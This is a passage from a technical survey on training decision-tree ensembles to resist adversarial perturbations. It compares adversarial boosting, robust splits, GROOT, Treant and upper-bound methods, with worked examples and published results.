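| 0.50 or above | +1.0 | +2.1 |

The old stumps still leave the point vulnerable after this. Moving it from 0.52 to 0.45 lowers its score from 2.1 to 0.1, so a small change to another feature could then flip the prediction.

A network could instead move the threshold itself. Suppose it uses the smooth function tanh((x − b)/0.05), with b at 0.50. The score at 0.45 is about −0.76, and lowering b raises it. Small gradient steps can move b to 0.40, where the scores are about 0.98 for the original point and 0.76 for the attacked copy. The function then no longer has a threshold at 0.50, and the attack lowers the score by only 0.22.

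The count of eleven assumes that every stump has leaf values of the same size. A boosting algorithm that allowed larger leaf values could correct the copy in one round. It could also cancel an old stump exactly by adding one at 0.50 with the signs reversed, so leaving old trees unchanged does not limit what the ensemble can eventually represent. But a greedy algorithm is unlikely to cancel the old stumps, because that would raise the copy's score and lower the original's, while adding a stump at 0.40 raises both.

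### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues introduced adversarial boosting in 2016 and tested it on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. In every round, they attacked the current ensemble on all 11,876 training images. The attacker could change up to 28 of an image's 784 pixels by any amount. They chose 28 because it is the length of the image's diagonal in pixels, and changing so few pixels cannot make a 2 look like a 6.

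They added the attacked images, correctly labeled, to the originals, fitted the next tree to the combined set, and made new attacked images for the following round. Over 1,000 rounds, the training used more than 11 million attacked images, but never more than 24,000 images at a time. The trees needed six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate. Adversarially trained networks often need extra capacity too.

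The hardened model had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary boosted model. The difference is about one image in 1,990, so hardening did not reduce accuracy here. Under the L0 norm, the hardened model was the most robust in the study, which also included a neural network and a support vector machine. But it was clearly less robust than the ordinary boosted model under L1, L2 and L∞.

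The exact solver never finished on the hardened model, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the smallest change it found within an hour. Because a smaller change may exist, the gain under L0 may be overstated, while the losses under the other three norms are at least as large as reported.

### Early trees or the wrong norm?

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason that "may explain" these losses: attacked images from later rounds affect only the later trees, and the fragile trees from the first few rounds remain in the final model. In a network, each new attack can change every weight.

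As evidence, they trained a boosted model on the same digits with robust splits, which take the attacker into account from the first tree onwards. The number of trees, their depth and the step size were the same as in Kantchelian and colleagues' model. The average minimal distortion under L∞ was 0.315, compared with 0.064 for an ordinary model, and accuracy was only slightly lower, at 99.7% instead of 99.8%. Robustness under L1 and L2 also improved.

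But the two methods also differed in their threat models. Chen and colleagues trained against changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, while adversarial boosting had trained against changes of any size to a few pixels. An attacker who can change a pixel by any amount can cross any threshold on that pixel, however distant. Training against such an attacker therefore favours spreading the evidence over many pixels, but doesn't favour keeping thresholds away from the data.

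An ensemble of 100 stumps, each testing a different pixel, might classify an image correctly by 90 votes to 10. If the pixels tested by the 90 correct stumps are each 0.01 from their thresholds, an attacker who can change 28 pixels can only reduce the vote to 62 against 38, but one who can change every pixel by 0.01 can flip all 90 votes. To fool a model with only one stump, whose pixel is 0.5 from its threshold, an attacker needs to change only that pixel, but by at least 0.5. Robustness under L0 can therefore improve while robustness under L∞ gets worse, even if the training algorithm can revise every tree.

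Andriushchenko and Hein removed this mismatch in a 2019 experiment. They ran adversarial boosting with L∞ attacks, using equal numbers of original and attacked points in every round, then tested the models under the same norm and budget, computing robust accuracy with an exact solver. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for adversarial boosting, ordinary boosting, the robust splits of Chen and colleagues, and Andriushchenko and Hein's own method, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

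| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary | Adversarial boosting | Robust splits | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 19.0 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 93.4 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 62.4 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.7 |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
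| Traffic signs, 100 limit against roadworks | 8/255 | 94.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 95.3 |
| Traffic signs, 30 limit against 70 | 8/255 | 68.6 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 79.1 |

Adversarial boosting improved on ordinary boosting on seven of the eight datasets. On the digits 2 and 6, it raised robust accuracy under L∞ from 10.4% to 84.9%, whereas the 2016 version had reduced L∞ robustness on the same digits. Both versions kept the early trees in the model, so keeping them cannot by itself explain the 2016 losses. The choice of norm is a more likely cause, although the attack and other training settings also changed.

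Even with matching norms, adversarial boosting was less robust than the upper-bound method on all eight datasets and less robust than robust splits on six. It also reduced ordinary accuracy on the digits 2 and 6 from 99.6% to 97.7%, while the other two robust methods stayed above 99%.

Robust splits and the upper-bound method also leave old trees unchanged, so that alone cannot explain the gap. The early trees in adversarial training must also be fragile. The other two methods avoid this fragility because they account for the attacker when choosing every tree's splits.

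The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to adversarial boosting. Ten rounds of random search are few for an image with 784 pixels, and the leaf-based search that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 finds much smaller harmful changes. Andriushchenko and Hein also say they used held-out data to choose the best version of their own models and of the robust-split models, but they do not mention doing so for adversarial boosting.

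### New splits that no attack has tested

Later trees can be fragile too. In each round, the attacker perturbs points to fool the ensemble built so far. The algorithm then fits a new tree to the original points and their perturbed copies as if both were fixed, without checking whether an attacker could move a point across one of the new tree's thresholds.

The problem is clearest for a feature that no earlier tree has used. Changing such a feature cannot affect the score, so the search that Kantchelian and colleagues used does not change it. If the feature is 0.48 for the negative points and 0.52 for the positive points, it has the same values in their attacked copies. A threshold at 0.50 then separates the classes perfectly in the training data, and the new tree adopts it just as an ordinary tree would. The Cube attack is a little better because it changes unused features at random, and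 some of those changes cross the future threshold.

The next attack can exploit the new split, and later trees can then begin to offset it. A neural network also trains on slightly outdated attacks, but it can reverse a harmful update. In boosting, each fragile split stays in the model, so additional trees have to compensate for it. Small leaf values limit the harm from each fragile split.

The thresholds that Andriushchenko and Hein found in their models of the digits 2 and 6 fit this account. More than 80% of MNIST pixels have a value of exactly 0 or 1, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot move those pixels across a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. The upper-bound method placed almost all its thresholds in that range. Adversarial boosting, like ordinary boosting, often placed them very close to 0 or 1. Many of its splits were therefore easy to cross, but the ensemble as a whole still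 had a robust accuracy of 84.9%.

The plot does not show when these thresholds entered the model. If most came from the first few rounds, that would support Chen and colleagues' explanation. If they appeared throughout training, untested new splits would be the more likely problem.

### Too many copies of one class

Adding attacked copies can also distort the balance of the training data. *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, 2019) studies a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker wants to qualify for a loan, so they only change records of people who earn less. About three-quarters of the records are in this class. If each of them gains one attacked copy, the share rises to about 86%, and predicting a low income is correct more often on the training data.

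Their alternative changes the loss instead of adding rows. Every threshold in a tree comes from values in the training data, so they can divide the possible changes into a finite number of groups that no tree could tell apart. They take one change from each group and combine the losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_m for a training point into

log(e^ℓ₁ + … + e^ℓ_m).

This is a smooth approximation of the largest loss. If three possible changes produce losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the result is about 2.33. When the boosting algorithm computes the slope, it gives the three changes weights of 12%, 16% and 72%. The weights always sum to 100%, so a person with many possible attacks still counts as one person. But the number of groups can grow very quickly when the attacker can change several features at once.

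The table gives results against the strongest attacker. Precision is the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners, recall is the share of high earners the model finds, and F1 combines the two. The attack does not affect recall, because the attacker never changes a high earner's record.

| Training method | Recall | Precision under attack | F1 without attack | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
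| Ordinary boosting | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.693 | 0.630 |
| Adversarial boosting | 0.505 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.626 |
| Smooth worst-case loss | 0.663 | 0.653 | 0.710 | 0.658 |

Adversarial boosting resisted the attack, losing only 0.005 in F1, but it missed almost half of the high earners even without an attacker. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the extra low-income records. Leaving old trees unchanged cannot explain the difference between the two attacker-aware methods, because both did so. However, these results come from only one dataset with one split into training and test data, and the differences in F1 are small. The imbalance cannot explain the 2016 result, because Kantchelian and colleagues attacked every image of both digits.

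### Retraining the whole model once

Another option is to attack a finished model, add the attacked copies to the training data, and train a new model from scratch, so that every tree is built after the attack. Rajhans and Khawarey tried this in 2026 using Square Attack with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations, adding one attacked copy for every four original rows. They measured the results with their robustness index, which averages accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3.

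On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001. The forest's index fell from 0.769 to 0.720. On the UNSW-NB15 network traffic data, XGBoost's index rose by 0.075 and the forest's rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but the forest's accuracy at the largest budget was still only 7%.

The large gain for XGBoost shows that training on attacked examples can help trees considerably. Rajhans and Khawarey also trained their neural networks on FGSM examples, which raised the index by only about 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2% to 4%. These results don't show whether the method suits trees better than networks, because the networks were trained with a budget of only 0.05 and tested against a different attack.

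They suggest that the forest on the phishing data got worse because the training budget was too large for a model that was already fairly robust, but they did not test smaller budgets. The drop of 0.049 could also be partly chance, since the test used 300 inputs and the paper gives no spread for this comparison. The permanence of early trees cannot explain the drop, because a forest grows its trees independently.

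The gain for XGBoost is much too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Rajhans and Khawarey say that the attacked copies force the model to divide the input space more smoothly, although its output is still constant within each box. Another possible explanation is the position of the thresholds. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the phishing features as having only two or three possible values, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that software packages differ in where they place a threshold between two such values. If XGBoost's thresholds were very close to one of the values, training on copies with values in between could have moved them further away. Comparing the thresholds before and after retraining would be an easy way to check this.

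All these figures are also upper bounds on robustness, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training and did not certify robustness. Results under two other attacks were mixed. On the network traffic data, XGBoost's index rose by 0.045 under ZOO and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, but on the phishing data it fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. None of these tests used L1 or L2 attacks, so they could not detect the kind of loss that appeared in 2016.

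One round of retraining also lacks the repetition that adversarial training relies on. The copies expose weaknesses in the old model, but the new model may have different ones, as when the stump moved from feature A to feature C. Attacking each new model and keeping all the earlier copies would be closer to adversarial training for neural networks, but each round would take more time and memory than the last.

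Gerlach and colleagues (2025) consider such targeted copies redundant for trees, because robust splitting and robust boosting already account for the same changes implicitly. They therefore used only random noise as their data-based method. Andriushchenko and Hein's results mostly support this view. Rajhans and Khawarey did not train any models with robust splits, so it remains unclear whether retraining adds anything to those methods on security data.

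### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most direct test of the early-tree explanation would be to let adversarial boosting revise its old trees. The simplest version would keep every split and refit all the leaf values after each attack, or after every few rounds. Once the splits are fixed, the score is linear in the leaf values:

F(x) = Σ_l u_l·r_l(x),

where u_l is the value of leaf l, and r_l(x) is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Andriushchenko and Hein prove that the worst-case loss of a score of this form is convex in the leaf values, so the refitting problem has no poor local solutions to get stuck in. Finding the worst change for each input would still be hard. They apply the result only to the newest tree, but the same proof covers the leaves of all the trees together.

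In the simplified case, refitting could shrink the ten old stumps almost to zero and shift their weight to a stump that splits at 0.40. If refitting brought adversarial boosting close to the robust accuracy of robust splits, permanent leaf values would be the likely cause of the gap. If it made little difference, the thresholds would be the more likely cause, and the next step would be regrowing the early trees with the attacked copies from later rounds.

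Neither Chen and colleagues nor Andriushchenko and Hein report such a test. It would take less computation to measure robustness after different numbers of boosting rounds, using only the trees built so far. Chen and colleagues did this on MNIST for ordinary boosting and boosting with robust splits, and the model with robust splits was more robust at every size they plotted. They did not include adversarial boosting.

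## How are tree ensembles trained to be robust instead?

Robust training methods designed for trees take the attacker into account when choosing each split, so a fragile split is less likely to enter the model. They differ in how accurately and how quickly they compute the attacker's best response. Most assume that each split tests a single feature and that the attacker has an L∞ budget.

### Scoring a split after the attack

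A robust algorithm lets the attacker move the training points before it scores a split. For a split on feature j at threshold b, an attacker with budget ε can change the side of only the points in the set

ΔI = {i : |x_ij − b| ≤ ε},

which Chen and colleagues call the ambiguity set. With a score such as Gini impurity, where lower is better, the robust score is

S_robust(j, b) = max S(j, b),

where the maximum covers every way of sending the points in ΔI left or right. The algorithm keeps the split with the lowest robust score.

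Take eight training points with two features and an attacker with a budget of 0.1.

| Point | Class | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | − | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | − | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 4 | − | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 5 | + | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 6 | + | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 7 | + | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 8 | + | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A threshold at 0.50 on x₁ separates the classes perfectly, so its ordinary impurity is 0. A threshold at 0.50 on x₂ puts point 5 on the wrong side, which gives an impurity of 0.2, so ordinary training splits on x₁.

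Points 3 to 6 are within 0.1 of the threshold on x₁. If the attacker moves all four across, each side has two points of each class and the impurity rises to 0.5, the same as with no split. Only four of the eight points are safe. Robust training picks x₂ because no point is within reach of the threshold there, so the impurity stays at 0.2 and seven of the eight points are safe.

The attack on x₁ follows a general rule, which is to move points so that the mixtures of classes on the two sides of the split become more alike. A split is useless when the two mixtures are the same. Chen and colleagues prove that each such move lowers the information gain, another common split score, and that the same rule holds for Gini impurity. For a single tree, the algorithm therefore only has to find how many points of each class the attacker should send left. Their method takes time proportional to n² for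 each split, where n is the number of training points at the node.

### Four cases for boosting

Counting points is not enough in boosting, because each point has its own weight. XGBoost scores a split with two numbers per point: g, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score, and h, the rate at which that slope changes. If G and H are the sums of these numbers on each side of the split, the score is

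S = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ,

where λ and γ are constants that discourage complicated trees. Higher scores are better here, so the attacker tries to make the score as low as possible. With 20 points in the ambiguity set, there are about a million ways to send them left or right, and the algorithm would have to search them for every candidate split.

Chen and colleagues check only four of these arrangements and take the lowest score. If boosting has just started with the logistic loss, each of the eight points above has h = 0.25, with g = 0.5 for negative points and g = −0.5 for positive points. The table shows the resulting scores for splitting x₁ at 0.50, with λ and γ set to zero.

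| Case | Left side | Right side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No point moves | 4 negative | 4 positive | 4.00 |
| All points within reach go right | 2 negative | 2 negative, 4 positive | 1.33 |
| All points within reach go left | 4 negative, 2 positive | 2 positive | 1.33 |
| All points within reach swap sides | 2 negative, 2 positive | 2 negative, 2 positive | 0.00 |

The robust score for x₁ is 0. The split on x₂ scores 2.4 in all four cases, so it wins.

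Checking only the four cases can miss the worst attack. Suppose four negative points lie far to the left of a threshold, another four lie far to the right, and eight positive points lie just to its right, where the attacker can move them across. Each of the four cases gives a score of about 2.67. But if the attacker moves only four of the positive points, each side has four points of each class, and the true robust score is 0. The approximation can only err by making a split look more robust than it is. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that it has no guarantee.

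It takes very little computation, however, and needs only a small change to XGBoost's scoring code. The table gives some of Chen and colleagues' results for boosted trees. Distortions are averages under the L∞ norm. An exact solver computed the first four rows. The last five come from a label-only attack, so the true distortions in those rows may be smaller.

| Dataset | Training budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Distortion, ordinary | Distortion, robust |
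|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| covtype | 0.2 | 87.7% | 84.7% | 0.061 | 0.081 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| webspam | 0.05 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
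| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.049 | 0.156 |

The image datasets gained the most and lost no accuracy, much like the earlier model of the digits 2 and 6. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, so a threshold can sit far from both values. Ordinary tabular data often has no such gap. On cod-rna, a dataset of genetic sequences, accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points and the average distortion reached only 0.054, about a quarter of the budget used in training. That budget was probably too large for the data. Andriushchenko and Hein later used 0.025 for cod-rna so that robust models could stay reasonably accurate.

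Some of the robust models also had deeper trees (eight levels instead of six on the breast-cancer dataset, for example) because they needed the extra capacity to match the accuracy of ordinary models. Making ordinary trees shallower does not provide the robustness that robust splits do. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues found ordinary models much less robust than robust ones at every depth they tried.

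### The exact loss for boosted stumps

Another weakness of Chen and colleagues' boosting method is that it computes each point's g and h from the current model's score on the unattacked input. Suppose the existing trees give a training point a margin of 2, but an attacker could lower it to −2. The method fits the new tree as if this point were already well classified, although an attack would change its predicted class.

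Andriushchenko and Hein instead use the lowest margin the attacker can cause. With the exponential loss, this raises the point's weight from about 0.14 to about 7.4. Training therefore fits new trees mainly to points whose predictions an attacker can flip, including those the model currently gets right.

For boosted stumps under an L∞ budget, the training algorithm can compute this worst case exactly, one feature at a time. When it considers a new stump on feature j, the worst cases for all other features stay the same, so it only has to recompute the one for feature j. For each candidate threshold, it then searches for the two leaf values that minimise the total worst-case loss. This search is reliable because the loss is convex in the leaf values.

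In the eight-point example, the exponential loss starts at 8, or 1 for each point. No stump on x₁ at 0.50 can lower the worst-case loss, because any pair of leaf values that lowers the loss on the four safe points raises it at least as much on the four within reach. On x₂, leaf values of about −0.69 on the left and +1 on the right lower the loss to about 5.1. The right side has only positive points, so a larger leaf value there would lower the loss further, but Andriushchenko and Hein cap leaf values at about 1. They found that this cap noticeably helped to prevent overfitting.

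The choice of candidate thresholds matters too. Ordinary algorithms usually try only the midpoints between neighbouring values, and so does Chen and colleagues' method. But the robust score also changes when a threshold comes within ε of a point, because the attacker can then push the point across it. On x₁, a threshold just above 0.40 keeps six points safe, while any midpoint keeps at most five. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore try thresholds just outside x_ij − ε and x_ij + ε for every training point. This gives up to 2n thresholds per feature, and each requires a pass over all n points. Adding one stump to an ensemble of T takes O(n²T log T) time per feature.

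They also trained stumps with the simpler per-tree upper bound. The table compares both versions with ordinary stumps and with Chen and colleagues' robust splits. The figures are exact robust accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary | Robust splits | Upper bound | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 1.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 45.5 | 69.5 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
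| cod-rna | 0.025 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Traffic signs, 100 limit against roadworks | 8/255 | 90.1 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| Traffic signs, 30 limit against 70 | 8/255 | 46.3 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 72.4 |

Optimising the exact loss gave little more robustness than optimising the upper bound, which took about a quarter of the training time on average. Both methods beat robust splits on every dataset here except diabetes. Part of this lead may come from tuning or the choice of loss function, since Andriushchenko and Hein tried fewer ensemble sizes for the robust-split models and trained them with a different loss. Some of the winning models were very small, such as the exact method's two-stump model for breast cancer.

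### An upper bound for deeper trees

The exact calculation does not extend to deeper trees, so Andriushchenko and Hein train those with the upper bound alone. For a new tree f, the bound on the loss at training point i is

L(G̃_i + min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y_i·f(x_i + δ)),

where G̃_i is the sum of the worst cases of the existing trees. The algorithm stores G̃_i for each point and grows the new tree one split at a time. A point near a threshold counts in both branches, because the attacker can send it down either one.

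Greedy growth could still raise the bound for the tree as a whole, since an attacker can sometimes move a point between distant branches. After growing each tree, the algorithm therefore works from the bottom up and removes splits that don't lower the bound. Andriushchenko and Hein prove that every new tree then reduces the bound on the training loss. This guarantee covers only the training data, so robustness on new inputs still has to be tested. Adversarial boosting and the four-case approximation have no similar guarantee.

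Training time grows with n², where n is the number of rows, compared with n log n for XGBoost. Training on ten times as many rows therefore takes 100 times as long, which matters for tables with millions of rows.

Deeper trees usually had higher robust accuracy than stumps. On the MNIST digits 2 and 6, trees reached 95.2% with two levels of splits, 96.2% with four and 97.0% with eight, compared with about 91% for stumps. On the small diabetes dataset, however, stumps trained with the exact loss did better, reaching 68.2% compared with 64.3% for trees with four levels.

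The method also handles more than two classes by training one ensemble per class. Its robust accuracy on all ten MNIST digits was 87.5% with a budget of 0.3, compared with 68.8% for Chen and colleagues' model. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1, it was 76.8%, compared with 34.9%. These gaps overstate the difference between the methods, because Andriushchenko and Hein's trees had up to 30 levels and Chen and colleagues' had eight.

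### Treant and GROOT

Other researchers worked on single trees, which people can read and which can also be combined into a forest. Treant, a method from 2020, lets the user describe the attacker with rules about which features can change, by how much, and how much effort each change takes. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, explain that Treant minimises the loss under attack directly, without a split score. It lists every possible attack in advance and runs a numerical solver to choose the predictions for each candidate split. It also enforces a condition called attack invariance, which prevents later splits from making the tree less robust. The number of attacks to list can double with every added rule, so Treant soon becomes slow.

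Vos and Verwer's own method, GROOT, goes back to robust split scores and computes them with a formula. Suppose that a split sends 30 of 40 legitimate payments left, and that only fraudsters try to evade the model. Of the 40 fraudulent payments, 10 are certain to go left, 5 are certain to go right, and the attacker can send the other 25 either way. The split is useless if 75% of the fraudulent payments also go left, which makes 30 in total. The attacker therefore sends 20 of the 25 left and the other 5 right. In general, the number to send left is

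x′ = (L₀R₁ + L₀I₁ − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀),

where L and R count the points that are certain to go left or right, I counts those the attacker can move, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for legitimate and fraudulent. The algorithm rounds the result to a whole number and keeps it between 0 and I₁. A similar formula covers attacks on both classes.

The formula takes the same time however many points are within reach. GROOT considers up to 3n thresholds per feature: each training value, and the values ε below and ε above it. Sorting these takes the most time, so training time grows with n log n, as it does for an ordinary tree. After each split, GROOT randomly assigns the points within reach to the two sides so that the number on each side matches the attacker's best response. Each of these points then continues down one branch only, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein count it in both.

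Users can set a different budget for each feature, or allow a feature to change in only one direction. They can also set the share of attackers expected to try evading the model. A lower share makes the tree less conservative.

Vos and Verwer compared the methods on 14 datasets, using trees with at most four levels and an L∞ budget of 0.1. Robust accuracy averaged 55.9% for ordinary trees, 74.9% for Chen and colleagues' method, 76.6% for Treant and 76.9% for GROOT. The difference between Treant and GROOT is too small to show that either is more accurate. Treant did better on the 208-row sonar dataset (50.0% against 43.2%), and GROOT did better on the 4,601-row spambase dataset (87.4% against 83.7%). GROOT was about 100 times faster than Treant on average. Vos and Verwer modified Treant to match this threat model because the original version did poorly in preliminary tests.

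A later version of the paper, Vos and Verwer (2021), extends GROOT to random forests and reports training times of seconds to minutes. GROOT trains each tree in the forest robustly on its own, so it does not account for how an attacker might combine weaknesses in several trees.

### How close greedy training comes to the best tree

All these methods choose one split at a time, which can fail badly. For example, a dataset might have four equal groups of points at the corners of a square, negative at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) and positive at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Any first split leaves both sides evenly mixed, so an algorithm that requires an immediate improvement stops and gets half the points wrong. A tree with three splits, all at 0.5, would classify every point correctly and keep each one 0.3 away from the nearest threshold.

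Vos and Verwer, in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), search for the best robust tree of a given size instead. Finding it looks like a two-sided problem, because the tree should minimise the errors that the attacker tries to maximise. They turn it into a single minimisation by counting errors. An attack on a training point succeeds if the attacker can bring the point to any leaf with the wrong label. In simplified form, the problem is to

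minimise Σ_i e_i subject to e_i ≥ r_il + w_il − 1 for every leaf l.

r_il is 1 if the attacker can bring point i to leaf l, and w_il is 1 if that leaf has the wrong label for the point. If both are 1 for any leaf, e_i must be 1 and the point counts as an error. Standard solvers can then choose the splits and labels together. If the solver finishes, no tree of that size has higher robust accuracy on the training data than the one it returns. In practice, this guarantee is limited to small problems because finding the best tree is hard even without an attacker.

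Vos and Verwer compared optimal trees mainly with two greedy methods, GROOT and Treant. The optimal trees scored best, but the greedy methods came close. Greedy choices therefore seem to reduce robustness only slightly on typical datasets, at least for single trees. The experiments did not establish whether the same is true of boosted ensembles.

They also describe a limit on the robust accuracy of any type of model. Two points of different classes conflict if the attacker could move both to the same place, because no model can give that place two different labels. Under an L∞ budget, this happens when the points are at most 2ε apart on every feature. They pair off as many conflicting points as possible, using each point at most once. Every model must get at least one point in each pair wrong under attack.

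In the eight-point example, point 5 conflicts with points 3 and 4, and there are no other conflicts. Both conflicts involve point 5, so only one non-overlapping pair can be formed, and no model, including a neural network, can keep more than seven of the eight points safe. The single split on x₂ keeps seven safe. A similar calculation on a real training set would show whether low robust accuracy reflects a poor training method or classes that lie too close together for the chosen perturbation budget.

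### Changing only the labels

Pairing off conflicting points can also make a finished tree more robust. Leaf relabelling keeps every split and chooses new labels for the leaves. Suppose a tree splits the eight points on x₂ at 0.50 and then splits the left-hand group on x₁ at 0.50. It labels the leaf containing only point 5 "positive" and classifies all eight points correctly. But the attacker can move points 3, 4 and 5 across the second threshold, so only five points are safe. Changing that leaf's label to "negative" misclassifies point 5 but makes points 3 and 4 safe, so seven points are now safe.

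With two classes, finding the best leaf labels for fixed splits is much easier than finding the best tree. Two points of different classes conflict if the attacker can bring both to the same leaf. The largest number of conflicting pairs that share no points equals the smallest number of points that a labelling must fail to classify robustly, and standard algorithms find both quickly. This gives the best labelling for those splits on the training data, but it cannot correct badly placed thresholds. For example, if the attacker can move every point across the root threshold, the best labelling may predict the larger class everywhere.

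Relabelling is also harder in an ensemble because whether a leaf does harm depends on how the other trees vote. The closest equivalent for boosted trees would be to refit all the leaf values together after an attack, as suggested earlier for adversarial boosting.

### Eight methods on six datasets

Gerlach and colleagues compared most of these methods in 2025, giving each method up to 48 hours per dataset for tuning, training and verification. The larger datasets had at most 10,000 rows. The perturbation budgets used in the test ranged from about 0.00015 on the fraud data to 0.06 on the credit data. They tuned the training budget along with the other settings, because the best budget for training may differ from the one used in the test.

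The comparison includes ordinary forests, ordinary boosted trees, and four kinds of robust forest: GROOT, Chen and colleagues' robust splits, Treant, and a forest trained on data with random noise. It also includes boosted trees with robust splits and Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps. The table gives median robust accuracy over seven runs, in percent.

| Method | Wine | Malware | Ionosphere | Credit | Fraud | Adult |
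|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 86 | 41 | 83 | 70 | 10 | 84 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 84 | 45 | 80 | 66 | 3 | 81 |
| GROOT forest | 86 | 58 | 92 | 69 | 76 | 84 |
| Robust-split forest | 88 | 57 | 88 | 71 | 73 | 85 |
| Noise-trained forest | 84 | – | 88 | 50 | – | – |
| Treant forest | 77 | – | 88 | 66 | – | – |
| Robust-split boosted trees | 87 | 46 | 80 | 70 | 41 | 85 |
| Robust boosted stumps | 83 | 60 | 90 | 72 | 78 | 85 |

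Robust training made the largest difference on the fraud data, where an ordinary forest had only 10% robust accuracy and three of the robust methods had more than 70%. It made little difference on the wine, credit and Adult datasets, where ordinary models did almost as well once their depth and other settings had been tuned for robustness.

Treant consistently ran out of time on the three larger datasets. The noise-trained forests have no results there either, because of time limits and other problems. Even on the small Ionosphere dataset, training one Treant forest took 2,905 seconds, while GROOT took half a second and had a higher robust accuracy. The boosted stumps took 36 seconds on Ionosphere and 47 minutes on the fraud data, where GROOT took 2.5 seconds. These times cover only the training of the final model, so tuning would multiply the difference. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that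 the GROOT and robust-split forests offer the most robustness for their training time.

Some of the high scores may be less impressive than they look. A model that always predicts the larger class is perfectly stable, because no change to an input can alter its answer, but it would be useless for detecting fraud. The boosted stumps had the same median accuracy with and without an attack, 78% on the fraud data and 60% on the malware data. They may have relied on features the attacker could not exploit, or they may have mostly predicted one class. Gerlach and colleagues warn that tuning for robustness can lead a model to favor one class, but they report only accuracy, which cannot separate the two explanations. Precision and recall, which Calzavara and colleagues reported in their 2019 study of income data, would show the difference.

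The test budgets were meant to let attacks flip about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct answers, but in the final comparison attacks flipped about 87% of them on the fraud data and only about 1% on Adult. This may be because the forests in the comparison had different settings from those used to choose the budgets. The six datasets therefore test the methods at very different levels of difficulty.

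Boosted trees with robust splits did worse than Chen and colleagues' 2019 results might suggest. In Gerlach and colleagues' table, the method beat ordinary boosted trees on five of the six datasets and tied on Ionosphere, yet they say that it brought no improvement in robustness and that they do not know why. It was far behind the robust forests on the fraud data. The method may do poorly because it computes each point's weight without considering attacks on the earlier trees. The boosted stumps avoid this problem, but they also differ in depth and loss function, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

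### What changes under other norms

For a single split on one feature, L1, L2 and L∞ budgets of the same size give the same ambiguity set, because a change of 0.1 to one feature has size 0.1 under all three norms. The differences begin with the second split. Suppose a point is 0.06 from a threshold on one feature and 0.06 from a later threshold on another. Crossing both takes a change of size 0.06 under L∞, about 0.085 under L2 and 0.12 under L1. With a budget of 0.1, an L∞ or L2 attacker can therefore cross both thresholds, but an L1 attacker can cross only one of them.

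Under L1 or L2, robust splitting would need to record how much of the perturbation budget each point has left in each branch, which depends on the path the point took to get there. It doesn't need to do this under L∞. The exact loss for stumps fails under L1 and L2 for the same reason.

The upper bound for deeper trees remains valid under every norm, but it can become very loose. If 100 trees each test a different feature and every threshold is 0.1 away, an L1 attacker with a budget of 0.1 can cross only one threshold. The bound is computed as if the attacker could use the full budget against each tree, so it includes all 100 crossings. Training against this bound would make the model far too conservative.

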